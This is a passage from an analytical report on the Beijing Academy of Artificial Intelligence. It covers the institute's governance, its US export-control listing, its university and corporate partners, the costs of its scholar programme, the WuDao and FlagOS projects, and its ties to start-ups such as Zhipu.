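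This committee is easy to confuse with the academic committee that Xu and colleagues mention. Some accounts name Zhang Hongjiang as head of an academic body at BAAI, while others name the mathematician E Weinan. The simplest explanation is that there are two bodies, with Zhang leading the advisers and E leading the academic committee, but they could also have led the same body at different times. Settling this would require a dated list of members for each.

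Whether the scientists sit on an academic committee or an advisory committee affects how much power they have. Xu and colleagues recommend that an academic committee review candidates for senior research posts and propose research directions. An advisory committee might only meet during the annual conference and offer opinions.

### The Party organisation

BAAI almost certainly has to have a Communist Party organisation. The Party's constitution requires one in any research institute or social organisation with at least three full Party members, and the ministry's 2019 opinions repeat the requirement for new-type institutions. BAAI had more than 100 researchers in 2021, many of them from leading Chinese universities, so it very likely has at least three full Party members.

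The Party organisation's actual role at BAAI is undocumented, as is the name of its secretary. It could be a committee with influence over major decisions or a small branch that mostly holds meetings for its members. Xu and colleagues say that in companies with state investment, the Party organisation discusses major business decisions before the board takes them. They also want new-type institutions that are eligible for a full Party committee to set one up and let it steer their general direction. Their short passage on BAAI mentions its guidance, academic and evaluation committees but no Party committee, though BAAI may still have one.

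### The US Entity List

In March 2025 the US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List, along with dozens of other organisations, alleging that it was developing AI technology for military purposes. Suppliers, including non-American ones, now need a licence to send BAAI goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. The rules generally do not cover freely published software, so BAAI can still use open-source tools such as PyTorch, on which it built part of the training system for WuDao 2.0. Buying American hardware is harder, although the United States had already restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to all of China.

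To list an organisation, US officials need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is much lower than the one for a criminal conviction. A committee of several government departments can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The published grounds for a listing are usually brief, so outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

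BAAI objected that its work is nonprofit and open. Being nonprofit does little to answer the allegation, because the US decision is about what BAAI's technology is for, and nonprofit status concerns only what happens to an institute's income and property. A nonprofit can take a defence contract and spend all the money on research.

Openness is a better argument, but only for the work that BAAI has published. Anyone can inspect an open model and read its makers' description of it, and researchers can test whether it has been adapted for a military task. But armies can download open models too, and a public release reveals nothing about private contracts. The uses of BAAI's work that Du reported in 2021, weather prediction for the Winter Olympics and paperwork in local government, were civilian. These make it plausible that BAAI is mainly a civilian institute, but they cannot rule out other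 work.

Contracts, project funding and lists of users would be much better evidence for either side. BAAI's charter could also help by showing what it is allowed to do, and its annual reports to the civil affairs department should describe what it did. The charter and reports might not reveal classified work, but outsiders could use them to test BAAI's reply against something more specific than its nonprofit status.

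## How is BAAI tied to universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies?

BAAI had at least eight partners when it opened. Three were research institutions: Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), which runs a nationwide network of state institutes. The other five were companies: Baidu, Megvii, Meituan, Xiaomi and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DigiChina describes a coalition that these organizations backed, while BAAI calls such companies, universities and institutes its "founding members".

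Neither description explains what a partner had to do. No partnership agreement is public, so it is unclear whether partners paid a fee, lent staff or shared data, or what they got in return. Their later ties to BAAI vary a lot:

| Founding partner | Known ties |
|---|---|
| Peking University | Employs Huang Tiejun, BAAI's president and later council chair |
| Tsinghua University | Employs Tang Jie, a BAAI vice-president in 2019–2021 |
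| CAS | Employs Zeng Yi, first head of BAAI's ethics and safety centre |
| Megvii | Joint laboratory; council seat in 2021 |
| Xiaomi | WuDao 2.0 partner; council seat in 2021 |
| Baidu | Council seat in 2021 |
| Meituan | WuDao 2.0 partner |
| ByteDance | Still a partner in 2021, but no known project |

Founding BAAI seems to have mattered less than working with it later. JD.com was not one of the eight founders, but it had a joint laboratory with BAAI within a year. By 2021 Du also counted the ride-hailing company Didi as a close partner.

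BAAI had larger plans with CAS than the table suggests. In 2021 Huang said BAAI was building one model for physics, Tiandao, and another for the life sciences, Tianyan, and planned to merge both with WuDao eventually. CAS had studied these sciences for decades, and according to Du, BAAI would provide the computing power its researchers had lacked. It is unclear what became of either model. A more recent but weaker link is a May 2026 forum on AI chips, where BAAI and the CAS Institute of Software were two of the four organisers, according to Huanqiu's *聚焦智能芯片新架构 2026首届人工智能院士论坛在京举办* (2026).

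### People with two jobs

The closest ties to the three research partners were people who kept a job there while they worked for BAAI.

Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, was BAAI's president by April 2019. LabIndex's *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)*, a weak source, dates his successor's appointment to February 2024, and other accounts also put the change in 2024. Huang remains at BAAI as council chair.

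Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, was a BAAI vice-president by April 2019 and also led its centre for open data by January 2020. He was still deputy head for academic work in June 2021, when he presented WuDao 2.0's test results. There is no sign of a BAAI post after that. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of who owns China's leading AI companies, lists him with the founders of model companies because of his role at Zhipu, and lists Huang under state laboratories.

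Zeng Yi, of the CAS Institute of Automation, led BAAI's ethics and safety centre from 2019. He now heads Beijing-AISI, the city's separate safety institute, which makes it more likely that he has left BAAI. His list of advisory posts on the website of BrainCog, a research project on brain-inspired AI, does not mention BAAI. This is weak evidence that he has left, because the list covers committees rather than jobs and includes posts that ended years ago. Of the three, only Huang is known to have a BAAI role today.

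These arrangements let BAAI draw on professors' ideas, and often their students, without hiring anyone away from a university. They also make results hard to attribute. Du wrote in 2021 that many of BAAI's resident researchers came from Peking University, Tsinghua and CAS, and counted about a hundred researchers "in various levels of seniority and residency".

Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's former council chair, is a visiting professor at Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), according to AIR's *Visiting Professor*.

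### The Zhiyuan Scholars

BAAI reached many more academics through the Zhiyuan Scholars programme. It planned to choose about 100 people a year until 2021, for a total of 300. The four types of scholar were chief scientists, research project managers, established researchers and young scientists. Because the list of excluded topics is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether it rules out a few sensitive subjects or large parts of the field.

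By January 2020 BAAI had accepted 65 people, according to DigiChina, 47 of them established experts and 18 rising ones. (BAAI's own count three months earlier was 69.) Only four worked for companies. In his 2019 conference speech, translated by ChinAI, Huang complained that even the youngest scholar was not young enough, since Turing and Gödel had made their breakthroughs at 24.

BAAI had 94 scholars in late 2021. At Xinhua's rate of more than 500,000 yuan each, they would have cost at least 47 million yuan a year:

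94 × 500,000 = 47 million

All 300 at once would have cost at least 150 million:

300 × 500,000 = 150 million

The true cost may be higher, because DigiChina says research money and data come on top of a stipend, and it is unclear whether the 500,000 yuan covers both.

At the programme's launch, Zhang Guanglian put the city's funding for 2018 and 2019 at 340 million yuan, Huanqiu reported, an average of 170 million a year. The 94 scholars would have taken a little over a quarter of a budget that size. The full 300 would have taken almost nine-tenths, leaving hardly anything for computers or BAAI's own staff. The programme could therefore reach 300 only if the budget grew or if earlier scholars left as new ones joined. The figure of 94 may leave out scholars who had already left, so it doesn't prove that BAAI missed its target.

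The city treated the fellowship as one of its own talent schemes. A China University of Petroleum (2021) list of restrictions for funding applicants includes the Zhiyuan Scholars among the Municipal Commission's programmes, next to its fund for outstanding young scientists. Officials would check applicants against the list of scholars and refuse to support the same person twice. A scholar could use BAAI's money freely but might therefore lose the chance of another city grant.

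### From outside scholars to its own teams

In 2019 BAAI managed its research through the fellowship, the joint laboratories and its research projects, and two of the three relied heavily on people employed by other institutions. By late 2021 its own staff outnumbered the scholars. Beijing Daily reported a research team of more than 260, made up of 94 part-time scholars and more than 160 full-time researchers and engineers.

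Beijing Daily also says BAAI "assisted" in more than 1,470 papers in three years. That is between five and six papers for each member of the 2021 team, many of whom can't have been there from the start. The scholars' university groups probably wrote a large share of these papers, and their universities could also count them as their own.

There is no reliable figure for BAAI's staff after 2021. A copy of Wikipedia's article *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki gives about 100 employees in 2023. This number is probably out of date or covers only researchers, since Du gave a similar one in 2021. If it were right, BAAI would have lost more than a third of its full-time staff in two years. The number of scholars in 2026 is also unknown, although the city's 2023 draft plan included continuing the programme.

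BAAI's projects are better evidence that it has moved from mostly paying for other people's research to running its own and bringing in partners for what it lacks. In 2019 its showpieces were a list of scholars and a dataset from Megvii. Zheng says BAAI developed the four agents of June 2026 in-house. Outsiders still took part, but in a different role. For example, BAAI judged the heart-scan agent's diagnoses against those of leading doctors at Anzhen Hospital. How BAAI divides its budget between outside and in-house research is unknown.

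### The joint laboratories

BAAI opened its first joint laboratory with Megvii in April 2019, for image recognition and the design of AI models. By October it had opened a second with JD.com, but little is known about that laboratory's work. BAAI planned ten such laboratories with industry, but there is no evidence that it reached that number.

The institution that carried out a task at one of BAAI's joint laboratories would own all the results of work that BAAI paid for, according to Huanqiu. In most joint laboratories, the partners divide the rights to what they invent. In return, BAAI's laboratories were to be open to outside researchers and start-ups, and to hold at least 15 open days a year for the public, especially students.

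The Megvii laboratory's first product was the Objects365 dataset. The first version had over 600,000 images, with 10 million boxes marking 365 types of objects. The laboratory planned to expand the dataset to two million images within three years. It also ran an international contest that offered $10,000 to the winner of each track.

This was the dataset that led Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI, to doubt that BAAI added much to its partners' work.

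The laboratory's terms suggest why Megvii might have preferred BAAI to a university. BAAI paid and Megvii kept the results, while a university might well have wanted a share of them. But this doesn't answer Ding's question, because a subsidy is not a contribution to the research. If anything, it makes his question more pressing for the city, which provided the money.

### Testing Ding's doubt on WuDao

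Ding was more impressed by Peng Cheng Laboratory, a new government laboratory in Shenzhen, because it gave universities, institutes and smaller companies access to a large computing cluster. Computing power is therefore a fair test of BAAI, which did much better on WuDao than it had on Objects365.

Du reports that BAAI released WuDao 2.0 less than three months after the first version, partly because its researchers could use China's supercomputing clusters. Core members who had worked on national supercomputing projects helped them do so. The researchers also wrote FastMoE, a free system for training "mixture of experts" models, which contain many smaller networks and use only a few of them for each input. This lets a model have a huge number of parameters without a matching rise in computation. FastMoE ran on ordinary GPUs as well as on supercomputers, while Google's equivalent needed Google's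 own chips.

WuDao's 1.75 trillion parameters are also less impressive than they sound, because the design leaves most of them unused at any moment. The claim that parts of WuDao had beaten models from OpenAI and Google came from BAAI itself. Still, BAAI had brought together several research groups, supercomputer time and companies to try out the results. Alibaba's research lab, for example, was working with BAAI to design clothes using the image generator CogView. One university might have managed some of this, but probably not all of it so quickly. Ding's doubt therefore looks wrong about WuDao, though it was reasonable about Objects365, and much of WuDao's talent still came from the universities.

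FlagOS, a later project, shows more clearly what a neutral institute can add. It is free software that lets developers train the same AI model on chips from different makers. Huanqiu's *智源研究院携众智 FlagOS 亮相中关村论坛* (2026) reports that BAAI and its partners had used it for complete training runs on chips from six Chinese companies, including Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads. One cluster of about a thousand Hygon chips trained a model with 32 billion parameters. No chip maker has much reason to make a rival's products easier to use, so companies would probably not have done this work by themselves.

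### Start-ups

In May 2025 Huang called incubating AI companies a by-product of BAAI's work, according to *Huang Tiejun* (2025), from Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab. He said the institute's main task was original research, and he wanted it to be the "first stop" for people starting an AI career in Beijing. Three well-known model companies, Zhipu, Moonshot AI and ModelBest, have founders who took part in BAAI's projects, but all three companies also have ties to Tsinghua.

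Tang Jie and colleagues from Tsinghua founded Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, in June 2019, when he was already a vice-president of BAAI. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) traces the company to a Tsinghua research group and not to BAAI. That is correct about the company's founding, which came well before WuDao, but less complete about its technology. The paper that introduced GLM, the design behind Zhipu's models, lists both Tsinghua and BAAI as its authors' institutions.

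Zhipu had to disclose its shareholders when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Tsinghua holds 3.5%, according to WireScreen. BAAI is not among the shareholders by name, but a company called Innovation Zhiyuan (北京创新智源科技有限公司) is. In Zhipu's first funding round, Innovation Zhiyuan received 5% of the company in exchange for intellectual property appraised at 20.37 million yuan as of March 2021. It has since sold most of these shares, including one block for 80 million yuan in August 2025. The 0.21% it had left after the listing was worth about HK$109 million at the offer price.

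BAAI's ownership of Innovation Zhiyuan is unconfirmed. The name alone is weak evidence, because in 2019 the city was also planning a "Zhiyuan" fund for AI start-ups. The form of payment is stronger evidence, because a fund would normally invest cash, while an institute that had worked on the same models would have technology to offer. BAAI therefore probably did own part of Zhipu through this company, which could be checked in the Chinese business register. If so, the August 2025 sale alone brought in almost a quarter as much as the city had paid BAAI for 2018 and 2019. Tang, a BAAI vice-president who owned about 22% of Zhipu, would also have had an interest on both sides of the original deal. The appraisal offers some protection against too low a price, but it is unclear who at BAAI would have approved the terms.

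**Moonshot AI.** Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023, co-wrote the GLM and FastMoE papers. He had studied at Tsinghua and already had a start-up of his own, so BAAI was one of several organizations in his background. WireScreen found 13 direct shareholders in Moonshot's Beijing company in August 2026. Yang held 51.8%, and the others included two investment funds and Tencent. WireScreen does not name the remaining nine but describes them as individuals and partnerships. BAAI is neither, so it almost certainly has no direct stake in that company. It could still have an indirect stake through a partnership, or a share in a parent company abroad, which Chinese filings would not show.

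**ModelBest.** Tsinghua and BAAI released a Chinese language model called CPM in late 2020. Zeng Guoyang, a CPM author, later co-founded ModelBest, whose MiniCPM models still carry the name. Huanqiu reported that BAAI and ModelBest also launched an "accelerator" partnership at BAAI's conference in June 2026, but it did not give the terms. There is no evidence yet that BAAI owns shares in ModelBest.
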